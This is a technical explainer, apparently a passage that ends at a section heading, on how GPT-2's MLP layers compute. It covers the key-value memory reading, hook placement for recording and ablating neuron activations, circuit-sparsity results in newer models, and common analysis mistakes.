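# Analysing GPT-2's MLP layers neuron by neuron and layer by layer, with feed-forward blocks read as key-value memories

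## What an MLP layer in GPT-2 computes

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Given some text, each model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained the models on about 40 GB of text from web pages, as described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The models are small by current standards, but anyone can download their weights and run them, and much of the research on the internals of language models has used them.

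GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of blocks with the same design, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP layer processes each position separately and holds about two thirds of the block's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading MLP layers as memories, in which each hidden unit detects a pattern and outputs a fixed vector in response. On that reading, it's natural to record activations in the MLP layers and look there for what the model has stored. What we can conclude from these recordings depends on the arithmetic of the layer.

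### One token's path through a block

Take GPT-2 Small and some token in the middle of a sentence. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for the token, looks up another for its position in the text, and adds the two. The result is the starting state of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at that token position. Every later layer reads from this sum and adds to it. A copy of OpenAI's code on DagsHub, a code-hosting site, gives the whole block in a few lines, which amount to this:

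x ← x + Attention(LayerNorm₁(x))

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm₂(x))

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The MLP layer reads this normalised copy but adds its output to the residual stream itself, which stays unnormalised. Doubling the length of the residual stream vector at some position would therefore barely change the MLP layer's input or output, but the output would be a smaller part of the total.

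The attention layer computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current token's vector. When the MLP layer runs, that vector may therefore carry information about earlier words. The MLP layer processes each position separately, so if one of its neurons responds to "a sentence about military bases", attention has already brought the evidence for that to the current token.

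After the last block, the model applies one more LayerNorm and then the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses its transposed token-embedding matrix as the unembedding. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. In GPT-2 this split is exact only if you hold the divisor of the final LayerNorm fixed, because the divisor depends on all the terms.

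### How large the layers are

The four GPT-2 models differ in depth and in width d, the number of coordinates in the residual stream. In all four, the hidden vector of each MLP layer has 4d coordinates.

| Model | Layers | Width d | Neurons per layer (4d) | Neurons in all | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 355 million |
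| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 | about 1.5 billion |

Older papers often list the first two models at 117 million and 345 million parameters, repeating a counting error in the original paper. OpenAI corrected the error in the notes to its code, which are also on DagsHub.

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 has twice as many weights as the attention layer in the same block. Attention uses three d × d matrices to form the queries, keys and values and a fourth to project the result back, for a total of 4d² weights. The MLP layer uses a d × 4d matrix and a 4d × d matrix, for a total of 8d². In GPT-2 Small, each block has about 2.4 million attention weights and 4.7 million MLP weights.

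Geva and colleagues say that feed-forward layers contain two thirds of a transformer's parameters. This is right for the blocks, but too high for a small model as a whole, because the token embedding is also large. GPT-2 Small's embedding table has about 39 million parameters, and its MLP layers make up roughly 46% of the model's total, compared with about 63% in GPT-2 XL.

### The layer as a sum over its neurons

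Let x now stand for the normalised vector that enters the MLP layer. The layer multiplies x by an input matrix, adds a bias, applies a nonlinear function f to each resulting number separately, multiplies by an output matrix and adds a second bias:

m = f(x W_in + b_in)

MLP(x) = m W_out + b_out

In GPT-2 Small, m has 3,072 coordinates. Each coordinate is a neuron, and its value at a token position is that neuron's activation. A vector's coordinates depend on the basis, the set of directions used to write the vector as a list of numbers. The choice of basis for m isn't arbitrary, because f acts on each of these coordinates separately. There is less reason to expect the axes of the residual stream to be meaningful.

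The matrix formula hides the individual neurons. To bring them out, look at a single coordinate j of the product m W_out. By the definition of matrix multiplication it is

m₁W₁ⱼ + m₂W₂ⱼ + … + m₃₀₇₂W₃₀₇₂,ⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ is the entry of W_out in row i and column j. Write vᵢ for the whole of row i. Then Wᵢⱼ is just coordinate j of vᵢ, and the line above is coordinate j of the vector m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂. This holds for every j, so the two vectors are the same, and

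MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ + b_out

The input side comes apart in the same way. Activation mᵢ depends only on column i of W_in, which we can write kᵢ, and on one entry of the bias:

mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ + bᵢ)

Everything so far is exact. Geva and colleagues call kᵢ the key, vᵢ the value and mᵢ the memory coefficient. These names leave the mathematics unchanged but imply the hypothesis that keys match patterns a person could recognise and values favour tokens likely to follow those patterns.

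A neuron in GPT-2 Small thus has 768 input weights, one input bias and 768 output weights, 1,537 numbers in all, which are fixed after training. When the model runs, only mᵢ varies, so a neuron can change how much of its value it writes but not the direction. The layer's flexibility comes from mixing thousands of these fixed directions in different amounts.

The key-value formula is usually written without biases, but GPT-2's MLP layers have both an input bias and an output bias. The input bias sets a threshold for each neuron. If bᵢ = −3, the match x·kᵢ has to exceed 3 before f receives a positive number. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched five GPT-2 models, trained from different random starting points, for neurons that fired on the same inputs across the models. Those neurons typically had a large negative input bias and activated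 less often as a result. The layer adds the same output bias at every position, regardless of the text or which neurons activate.

In OpenAI's code, as in the formulas above, a key is a column of the input matrix and a value is a row of the output matrix. Gurnee and colleagues use column vectors, so their keys are rows and their values are columns. In GPT-2 Small, a key or value must have 768 entries; a slice with 3,072 runs along the wrong axis. Many analysts also fold the gain of the preceding LayerNorm into W_in, as Ferrando and colleagues describe. This changes the numbers in the key but not the layer's output, so two people comparing keys should check that they have treated the gain the same way.

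### A layer with three neurons

A toy example is small enough to work by hand. The residual stream has two coordinates, and the MLP layer has three neurons and no biases. The function f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The input is (1, 2).

| Neuron | Key | Match x·k | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
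| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (0, 2). The first coordinate is 0 because neuron 1 is active and adds 2 to it, and neuron 2 subtracts 2.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the unembedding reads A's logit from the first coordinate and B's from the second. Neuron 1 fires on this input, and its value adds more to A's logit than to B's, but the layer as a whole leaves A's logit unchanged and raises B's by 2.

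A neuron-level claim concerns one activation mᵢ or one contribution mᵢvᵢ, such as when the neuron fires, what it writes, or what changes when it is removed. A layer-level claim concerns the sum of the contributions. A claim can be true at one level and false at the other. On this input, neuron 1 promotes A but the layer does not. The layer's output also points exactly along the second coordinate, but none of the three values does, so no single neuron does what the layer does.

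The toy example was built to produce this result, but trained layers behave somewhat like it. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer ReLU model (not GPT-2) with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text, and found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. They then multiplied each value vector by the model's output embedding to find its top token, and did the same for the output of the whole layer. In every layer, on at least about 68% of the inputs, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its 4,096 values. Naming the tokens of individual neurons will therefore often miss the layer's top token. The result doesn't measure cancellation, since a sum can have a new top token without any two terms opposing each other.

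### How far the comparison with a memory goes

The word "memory" comes from an earlier kind of network. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2015) describes a model that answers questions about short stories, such as where the apple is after Sam picks it up, changes rooms and drops it. The model turns each sentence of the story into two vectors, one for matching and one for output. It takes the dot product of the question's vector with each matching vector, applies a softmax to these scores, and uses the resulting weights to average the output vectors.

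The formula is nearly the same as the sum over neurons. Geva and colleagues give the softmax as the only difference, though there is arguably a second. In the 2015 network, the memories are sentences that the model has just received, so they change with each story, whereas the keys and values of an MLP layer are weights that stay the same for every text. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) tested a closer relative in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*. They observed that a feed-forward layer becomes an attention layer if one replaces its ReLU with a softmax and drops the biases. They then trained transformers without feed-forward layers, using only attention over the context and a set of learned key-value pairs that don't depend on the context. These did about as well as ordinary transformers on standard language-modelling benchmarks. The analogy is therefore more than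 a similarity in notation, but as Geva and colleagues remark, it reveals little about what the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer do.

The softmax makes all the coefficients positive and has them sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values, and raising one coefficient lowers the others. In the toy layer the matches are 1, 2 and −1, which a softmax would turn into coefficients of about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. If the third key had matched with a strength of 3 instead, the first two coefficients would have dropped to 0.09 and 0.24, even though neurons 1 and 2 hadn't changed. In an MLP layer, which has no softmax, they would have stayed at 1 and 2. Whether a neuron fires doesn't depend on the others in its layer, the output vector can have any magnitude, and under ReLU it's possible for no neuron to fire.

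Comparisons between neurons should use the whole contribution mᵢvᵢ, because the memory coefficient mᵢ, the neuron's activation, doesn't reliably measure the size of that contribution. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten would make its activations ten times larger without changing what the layer computes. Nor is the coefficient a probability or a share of the output.

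GPT-2 departs from the picture in one more way, because its f is not ReLU. It uses GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined as

GELU(z) = z Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GPT-2's code computes this with an approximation from the same paper, 0.5z(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(z + 0.044715z³)]). For large positive z the factor Φ(z) is close to one and the function returns roughly z. For very negative z it returns roughly zero. In between it dips below zero, reaching its lowest point of about −0.17 near z = −0.75.

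A coefficient can therefore be slightly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a little of its value. In the toy layer, GELU gives coefficients of about 0.84, 1.95 and −0.16, and the output moves from (0, 2) to about (−0.75, 1.48). Neuron 3, which had a coefficient of zero under ReLU, now subtracts 0.48 from each coordinate. GELU also removes the clean division between active and inactive neurons that lets one count the zeros in a ReLU model. Nearly every neuron in GPT-2 contributes something at every position, so a count of "active" neurons depends on a threshold that the analyst picks.

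The best evidence that these small negative values matter comes from newer models. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer, they picked the neurons whose inputs to the nonlinearity were distributed least like a bell curve, and set those inputs to zero whenever they were negative. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of Llama and Mistral. Qwen needed 5%. At 1%, accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply. Accuracy stayed largely intact when they instead zeroed the negative inputs of enough ordinary neurons, between 20% and 50% of each layer, to raise perplexity by the same amount.

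Those three models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies the output of its nonlinearity by a second dot product with the input. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this second factor lets activations become strongly negative, which GPT-2's never do. The effect may therefore differ in size in GPT-2. Still, Kong and colleagues also saw distinct clusters in the negative range of such neurons in Pythia 1.4B, whose MLP layers have the same form as GPT-2's. It seems unwise to treat negative activations in GPT-2 as zeros until somebody has checked.

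### Recording and changing activations

An analyst reads these numbers from a real model with a hook, which is code attached to one point in the network that records or changes the vector passing through it. In GPT-2 Small, a hook on m records 3,072 activations per token in each layer, while a hook on the layer's output records 768 numbers per token, with all the contributions already summed.

Recorded activations need interpretation, partly because a neuron responds to its input only through the single number x·kᵢ. In the toy layer, the inputs (1, 2) and (1, −5) both give neuron 1 an activation of exactly 1. With 768 coordinates, inputs can differ in many more ways and still produce the same match. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and Gurnee and colleagues treat it as well known that individual neurons are often polysemantic. A high activation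 on one sentence may then come from any of the neuron's several triggers.

In an ablation, the analyst replaces an activation with zero, its average, or a value from some other input to test what depends on it. Kong and colleagues' clamping is an ablation restricted to negative inputs. In the toy layer, again with ReLU, setting neuron 1 to zero changes the output from (0, 2) to (−2, 2), so the logit of A falls by 2. Removing the entire layer leaves A's logit unchanged and lowers B's by 2. Neuron 1 therefore affects A's logit on this input, even though the layer as a whole does not. At the layer's output, the effects of removing each neuron separately add up to the effect of removing them all. Later in the network they generally don't, because each LayerNorm and nonlinearity there responds to the whole vector.

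Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. On the input (3, 2), neuron 1 has an activation of 3. Copying this activation into the run on (1, 2) changes the output to (4, 2), which is what the layer produces for (3, 2), because the two inputs differ only in what neuron 1 detects. In GPT-2, two prompts that differ by one word usually produce different activations in many neurons, so patching one neuron rarely reproduces the whole difference in output.

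## Where to attach an activation hook

An analyst might attach a hook at any of five points in or around an MLP layer, and the values recorded at each point are useful for different questions. Most people use one of two libraries. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes models, maintains a version of GPT-2 built from named PyTorch modules, and PyTorch can attach a hook to the input or output of any module. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, provides named hook points. Earlier versions of TransformerLens reimplemented each model, while version 3 wraps Hugging Face's code and renames many hook points. The next major version will drop the old loader, HookedTransformer, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

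### The five points

The table omits the prefix `transformer.h[i].` from the Hugging Face names and `blocks.{i}.` from the TransformerLens names, where i is the layer number. The names follow the mapping in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* and the printout of GPT-2's modules in *Deep Dive Into GPT-2*.

| Vector | Width in GPT-2 Small | Hugging Face | TransformerLens 3 | Older TransformerLens name |
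| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised MLP input | 768 | output of `ln_2` | `mlp.hook_in` | `ln2.hook_normalized` (before gain and offset) |
| Hidden vector before GELU | 3,072 | output of `mlp.c_fc` | `mlp.in.hook_out` | `mlp.hook_pre` |
| Hidden vector after GELU | 3,072 | output of `mlp.act` | `mlp.out.hook_in` | `mlp.hook_post` |
| MLP output | 768 | output of `mlp` | `mlp.hook_out` | `hook_mlp_out` |
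| Residual stream after the block | 768 | output of the block itself | `hook_out` | `hook_resid_post` |

The normalised MLP input contains everything the layer can respond to at that token. With this vector and the weights, you can recompute any neuron's activation. You can also patch in the input from another run, which changes this layer's input without directly editing the residual stream. The recording doesn't show which parts of the input the layer uses, or whether they came from attention or from an earlier MLP layer.

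Before GELU, each of the 3,072 numbers is a neuron's match with the input plus its bias, x·kᵢ + bᵢ. A hook here shows how close each neuron came to firing. Values of −4 and −8 both become practically zero after GELU, but the neuron at −4 was much nearer to its threshold. These numbers are a poor guide to a neuron's contribution, since a neuron at −8 has a value large in magnitude but writes almost nothing.

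The vector after GELU holds the activations, or memory coefficients, that multiply the values. With a hook here, you can see which neurons contribute at this token, and ablate or patch one of them. The hook captures only the coefficients; the direction each neuron writes in is in the weights. You also can't always recover how well the input matched a neuron's key, because GELU falls and then rises again below zero. An activation of −0.10, for example, could come from a pre-GELU value of about −0.25 or about −1.5.

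A hook on the MLP output suits questions about the whole layer, such as which tokens it favours or what happens when you remove it. You can't tell from the output which neurons were responsible, because the output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so there are at least 2,304 independent directions in which the activations could change without changing the output.

A hook on the residual stream after the block can show whether information is available to later layers at this position, but not which layer put it there. Subtracting the stream before the block from the stream after it doesn't isolate the MLP layer's contribution, because the difference also includes the attention layer's output. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation describes the `hidden_states` output, which returns the embedding and the output of every layer without hooks. For layer 11, hooking the block is safer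 because the library has long applied the final LayerNorm before storing the last entry in `hidden_states`.

In plain PyTorch, recording the activations of layer 5 takes a few lines:

```
recorded = {}

def save(module, inputs, output):
    recorded["m"] = output.detach()

handle = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.act.register_forward_hook(save)
model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The result has one row of 3,072 numbers per token. If the function returned a tensor, PyTorch would replace the activations with it, and the hook would ablate or patch activations instead of only recording them. The last line, which removes the hook, is important because an ablation hook left in place changes every later run. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that the library's `run_with_hooks` function removes its hooks automatically.

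You can check that the hooks are in the right place by adding the MLP output to the input of `ln_2`, which is the residual stream between the attention and MLP layers. The sum must equal the block's output. This check is worth doing because the documentation is inconsistent. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` both as the attention layer's output and as the residual stream after attention, while TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* takes that stream from `ln2.hook_in`. The same page notes that some models have no such midpoint. In Pythia and GPT-J, attention and the MLP both read the residual stream as it was before the block, so the MLP can't use the output of attention from the same block.

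### Why the MLP, and what the hook misses

A hook works just as well on an attention head as on an MLP layer. One reason to choose the MLP layer is that it holds two thirds of each block's weights, so it's a reasonable place to look for stored information. But its share of the weights doesn't show that any particular information is there.

The MLP layer also processes each position separately, so one input vector determines everything the layer does at a given position, and you can study the computation there without the rest of the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) shows this in its formulas for the block, where the attention term depends on every position up to the current one and the MLP term depends only on the current one.

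The reason to hook the hidden vector, rather than the layer's input or output, is that GELU acts on each hidden coordinate separately. Rotating the axes before GELU would therefore change what the layer computes, so researchers say the hidden vector has a privileged basis. This makes it reasonable to study coordinates one at a time, although it doesn't guarantee that any of them has a simple meaning.

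Neurons in the same layer also don't take input from one another. If you add 2 to the activation of neuron i, the layer's output changes by exactly 2vᵢ and the other 3,071 activations in that layer stay the same. Neurons in later layers, however, will respond to the change. Neurons in the same layer still often fire together because they all receive the same input.

Such a hook mainly misses the movement of information between positions. If a neuron in layer 10 fires on the last word of "The dogs near the house" because the subject is plural, the recording doesn't show which attention heads brought this information over or which word they read it from. To find out, the analyst has to record attention weights or patch head outputs. The hook also misses anything that bypasses the MLP layer, such as information that an attention head adds to the residual stream and the unembedding reads directly.

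### Hidden activations or layer outputs: a test in Llama

The most direct evidence on where to hook comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and much larger model than GPT-2. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched it for circuits, which are small sets of internal units that account for the model's behaviour on a task. If one kind of unit gives smaller circuits than another, it allows a more compact description of what the model is doing.

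The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars" it should prefer "have" to "has". The prompts followed four sentence templates, two with relative clauses. Each prompt had a counterpart in which the subject changed between singular and plural. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the units and 40 other pairs to test them. A unit was one coordinate at one token position, so the same neuron at two positions counted as two units. The model's preference, m, was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

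They scored each circuit in two ways, both times ablating units to their average over a dataset. Write m(all) for the preference of the intact model and m(none) for the preference when every unit is ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(circuit removed) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

with each term averaged over the test prompts. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit's units keep their real activations. Completeness, despite its name, should be low: it measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit. Suppose the intact model has a preference of 5, and ablating everything leaves 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the model without the circuit gives 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. High faithfulness with high completeness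 would mean that the circuit can do the job but so can other parts of the model.

Testing every set of units would take far too long, so the researchers gave each unit an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on m, and took the units with the highest scores. They began with integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the counterpart prompt to its value on the original, averages the gradient of m over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation.

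With this method, circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs at similar scores, even though Llama has more hidden coordinates to choose from (14,336 per layer, against 4,096 outputs). Arora and colleagues think the elementwise nonlinearity explains the difference. They also found that the scores of hidden activations varied more, with more extreme values, so fewer units were needed to reach the same total effect. The choice of hook point also affected which layers looked important. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden activations were spread more evenly through the model. Someone who hooked only the outputs could easily conclude that agreement happens at the very end.

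### RelP and the comparison with sparse autoencoders

Neurons still lagged slightly behind the features of sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features. A different attribution method, RelP, closed the gap. RelP runs the model normally, but when computing gradients it treats the divisor in each normalisation layer, the attention weights and part of the nonlinearity as constants. Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies its input by a number between zero and one, and RelP holds that number constant.

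The remaining nonlinear step is in Llama's gated MLP, which multiplies two functions of the same input. Backpropagation through this product counts its contribution twice, once through each factor, so RelP halves the gradient there to keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer. A unit's score is then the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the simplified gradient. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. The simplification affects only the choice of units, since the researchers scored the resulting circuits on the original model.

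GPT-2 has no gate to correct for, so the corresponding step would be to freeze Φ(z) in GELU. GELU reaches its minimum at z = −0.75, where the ordinary gradient is zero, so earlier units would get no credit for the neuron's activation of −0.17. With Φ(z) frozen, the slope is 0.23, and −0.75 × 0.23 equals the full activation of −0.17.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features for this task, and using neurons avoids both training an autoencoder and its reconstruction error. Hidden activations also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers withheld the counterpart prompts and scored units against a baseline of zero. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, and in both the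 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, neurons stayed competitive with autoencoder features. On another benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and an older gradient method had the same average error in Llama, 0.08. RelP's advantage may therefore lie mostly in ranking small units such as neurons.

The experiment that found the 200 neurons ablated other neurons but left attention running, so the 200 could do the job only with the help of the attention layers. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons encoding the subject's number appeared at "secretaries" and "near", while neurons encoding the verb's number appeared in very late layers at "cars". Attention had to carry the number between these words, because an MLP layer cannot move information from one word to another.

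The connections between neurons were also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, it took roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. The neurons were not always easy to interpret, either. An automatic description tied the positive activations of one of the most important neurons to the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), but the researchers found plural subjects in English in the texts that drove it most strongly negative. GPT-2's neurons can't use both signs in this way.

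Arora and colleagues also tried the method on questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the chat version of Llama. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that one neuron can have a large and specific effect, but it doesn't show that the neuron stores the answer. The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit also remain unexplained.

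None of these experiments used GPT-2. Its hidden vector has the same kind of privileged basis, so hidden activations should be the better choice in GPT-2 too. The size of the advantage could differ because GPT-2's MLPs aren't gated, and Arora and colleagues suspect that gated MLPs let a model represent more features without losing sparsity.

### Common errors

An MLP's neurons are its hidden activations, but it is easy to record the module's 768 outputs by mistake, because `mlp` is the obvious module to hook. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit research had compared autoencoder features with MLP outputs instead of hidden activations, which made the neuron basis look worse than it is. If the last dimension of the recording is 768, or a published neuron number such as 2,000 is out of range, the hook is recording outputs. Searching for modules by name can cause a similar mix-up,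 since every block has two called `c_proj`, one in attention and one in the MLP.

Values before and after GELU have the same shape, so their range is a better way to tell them apart. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, so a recording with values well below that comes from before GELU. Applying GELU to that recording should reproduce the one from after it. In an ablation, setting a neuron to zero has the same effect at either point, because GELU(0) = 0, but setting it to its mean does not. For example, a neuron's value before GELU might be −3 on nine tokens and 7 on a tenth. The mean is −2, which GELU turns into about −0.05, so setting the neuron to its mean before GELU almost switches it off. The mean after GELU is about 0.70.

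The weight layout of GPT-2 in Hugging Face's library is another source of mistakes. The library builds GPT-2's MLP from a module called Conv1D, which stores weights as inputs by outputs, while PyTorch's standard linear layer stores them as outputs by inputs. A short script in *Some clarification on Conv1D*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, shows that the two give identical results once you transpose the weights. The weight of `c_fc` therefore has the shape 768 × 3,072, the same as a standard linear layer that projects 3,072 numbers down to 768. Someone used to newer models can mistake GPT-2's input matrix for its output matrix without getting an error message. Keys are columns of `c_fc.weight` and values are rows of `c_proj.weight`, as in OpenAI's code, but in a model with standard linear layers, keys are rows and values are columns.

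Comparing raw weights with weights into which a library has folded LayerNorm can mislead even when every shape is right. Let g be LayerNorm's learned gain, o its learned offset and x̂ the vector before it applies either of them, so that x = g ⊙ x̂ + o, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Then

x·kᵢ + bᵢ = x̂·(g ⊙ kᵢ) + (o·kᵢ + bᵢ)

Folding replaces the key kᵢ with g ⊙ kᵢ and the bias with the second bracket. The new keys can compare very differently with one another. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but a gain of (2, 1) turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6.

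This mistake is now easier to make because TransformerLens has changed its default. The old loader folded LayerNorm automatically, while the new one keeps Hugging Face's raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that this call also centres the output weights, subtracting from each value the mean of its entries. Later LayerNorms would remove this mean anyway, so centring changes recordings of the MLP output and residual stream but not the model's predictions. Neuron activations before and after GELU should agree between the two versions up to rounding. If they agree and the keys don't, folding is the likely cause.

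The hook for the MLP input also has to be chosen carefully. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026) shows that `hook_normalized` in the old loader's LayerNorm code records x̂, before the gain and offset are applied. In compatibility mode, the old name `hook_mlp_in` refers to the residual stream before any normalisation. The safest check is to take one token, multiply its recorded input by the extracted key, add the bias, and compare the result with the recorded value before GELU. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the input, the key or the bias comes from the wrong place.

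## Reading a neuron as a key and a value

A hook returns numbers, such as an activation of 4.2 for a neuron at the last word of a sentence. To find out what the neuron responds to and how it affects the prediction, researchers often use a version of the procedure from the paper that proposed the memory reading. Geva and colleagues collected the texts that activated a neuron most, asked people what those texts had in common, and checked which words the neuron's value favoured. They used the 16-layer ReLU model described earlier, trained on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. Their figures don't describe GPT-2, and they number layers from 1.

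### The procedure

1. Split a large body of text into sentences and run the model on each one, recording the activations after the nonlinearity. Attention only looks back, so the activation at each position depends only on the prefix that ends there. One run on "I love dogs" gives three activations per neuron, for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".
2. For each neuron, keep the prefixes with the highest activations. You can update this list as you go and discard everything else.
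3. Have someone read the top 25 prefixes and name every pattern that occurs in at least three of them. The annotators, graduate students in language processing, also marked which prefixes contained each pattern. They classed a pattern as shallow if it was something like a repeated word and semantic if it was a shared topic.
4. Multiply the neuron's value by the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sort the tokens by score. This is vocabulary projection.
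5. Compare the highest-scoring token with the token that came next in the source text after the neuron's strongest prefix.

In GPT-2 Small, hooks on `mlp.act` in every layer cover all the neurons in a single pass over the text.

Neuron 895 in layer 5 is an example of what the third step produces. Of its 25 strongest prefixes, 21 end with the word "press". Some of these are about pressing a button in a video game, some are about press conferences, and one is about a wrestling move. The annotator recorded a shallow pattern (ends with "press") and a semantic pattern (news and the press) that fitted four prefixes. Three prefixes fitted neither pattern. Two of them end with "switched", but a pattern needs at least three examples to count. Someone who saw only the video game prefixes might have concluded that the neuron responds to text about pressing buttons.

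### Patterns in the keys

Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in all. Annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes, depending on the layer, contained at least one named pattern. Shallow patterns dominated the lower layers, and semantic ones were more common in the higher layers.

This is good evidence that a key's strongest examples aren't a random mixture, but weaker evidence that the key has a single meaning, since a typical key had three or four patterns even among its top 25 prefixes. Only one person annotated each key, so we don't know how often two people would have named the same patterns.

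The researchers also ran a second test that didn't rely on human judgement. For each of 1,600 keys, they removed the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 prefixes and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed it more than removing the first, as one would expect if many keys respond to how a prefix ends.

### What the values predict

Write E for the unembedding. The projection of a value v is then

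s = v E

with one score in s for each token. Geva and colleagues applied a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, but only the order of the tokens means much. Suppose a value gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0. A softmax makes these 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the neuron's activation is 3, it writes three times its value, the scores become 6, 3 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The order is the same for every positive activation. In GPT-2, a slightly negative activation reverses the order, and the neuron then favours the tokens at the bottom of the list. It's worth printing both ends.

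If a neuron works as a memory, its value should favour the tokens that tend to follow the pattern in its key. A test of every neuron in the model compared the value's top token with the token that followed the key's strongest prefix. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched, possibly because early layers don't write in the space the unembedding reads from. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%, or about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons.

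Geva and colleagues compare the 3.5% with a chance rate of 0.0004%, the success rate of guessing uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000 words. This is a very weak baseline, since always guessing "the" would do far better. But the test is strict, because a value could favour several sensible continuations and still fail if the Wikipedia article used a different one. The researchers also found that values ranked the actual next token higher towards the upper layers.

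They then picked out the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the actual next word after at least one of the corresponding key's 50 strongest prefixes. The strength of these matches varies widely. One value in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" came next in 92% of the key's top 50 examples, including "owing in large part". A value for "jail" also counts as a match, although "jail" came next in only two of the 50 examples (4%).

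The key-value memory account, in which a neuron's key matches a recognisable pattern and its value promotes the likely continuation, fits some neurons in the upper layers very well. These results don't support it as a description of the typical neuron.

### Why one neuron rarely settles the layer's prediction

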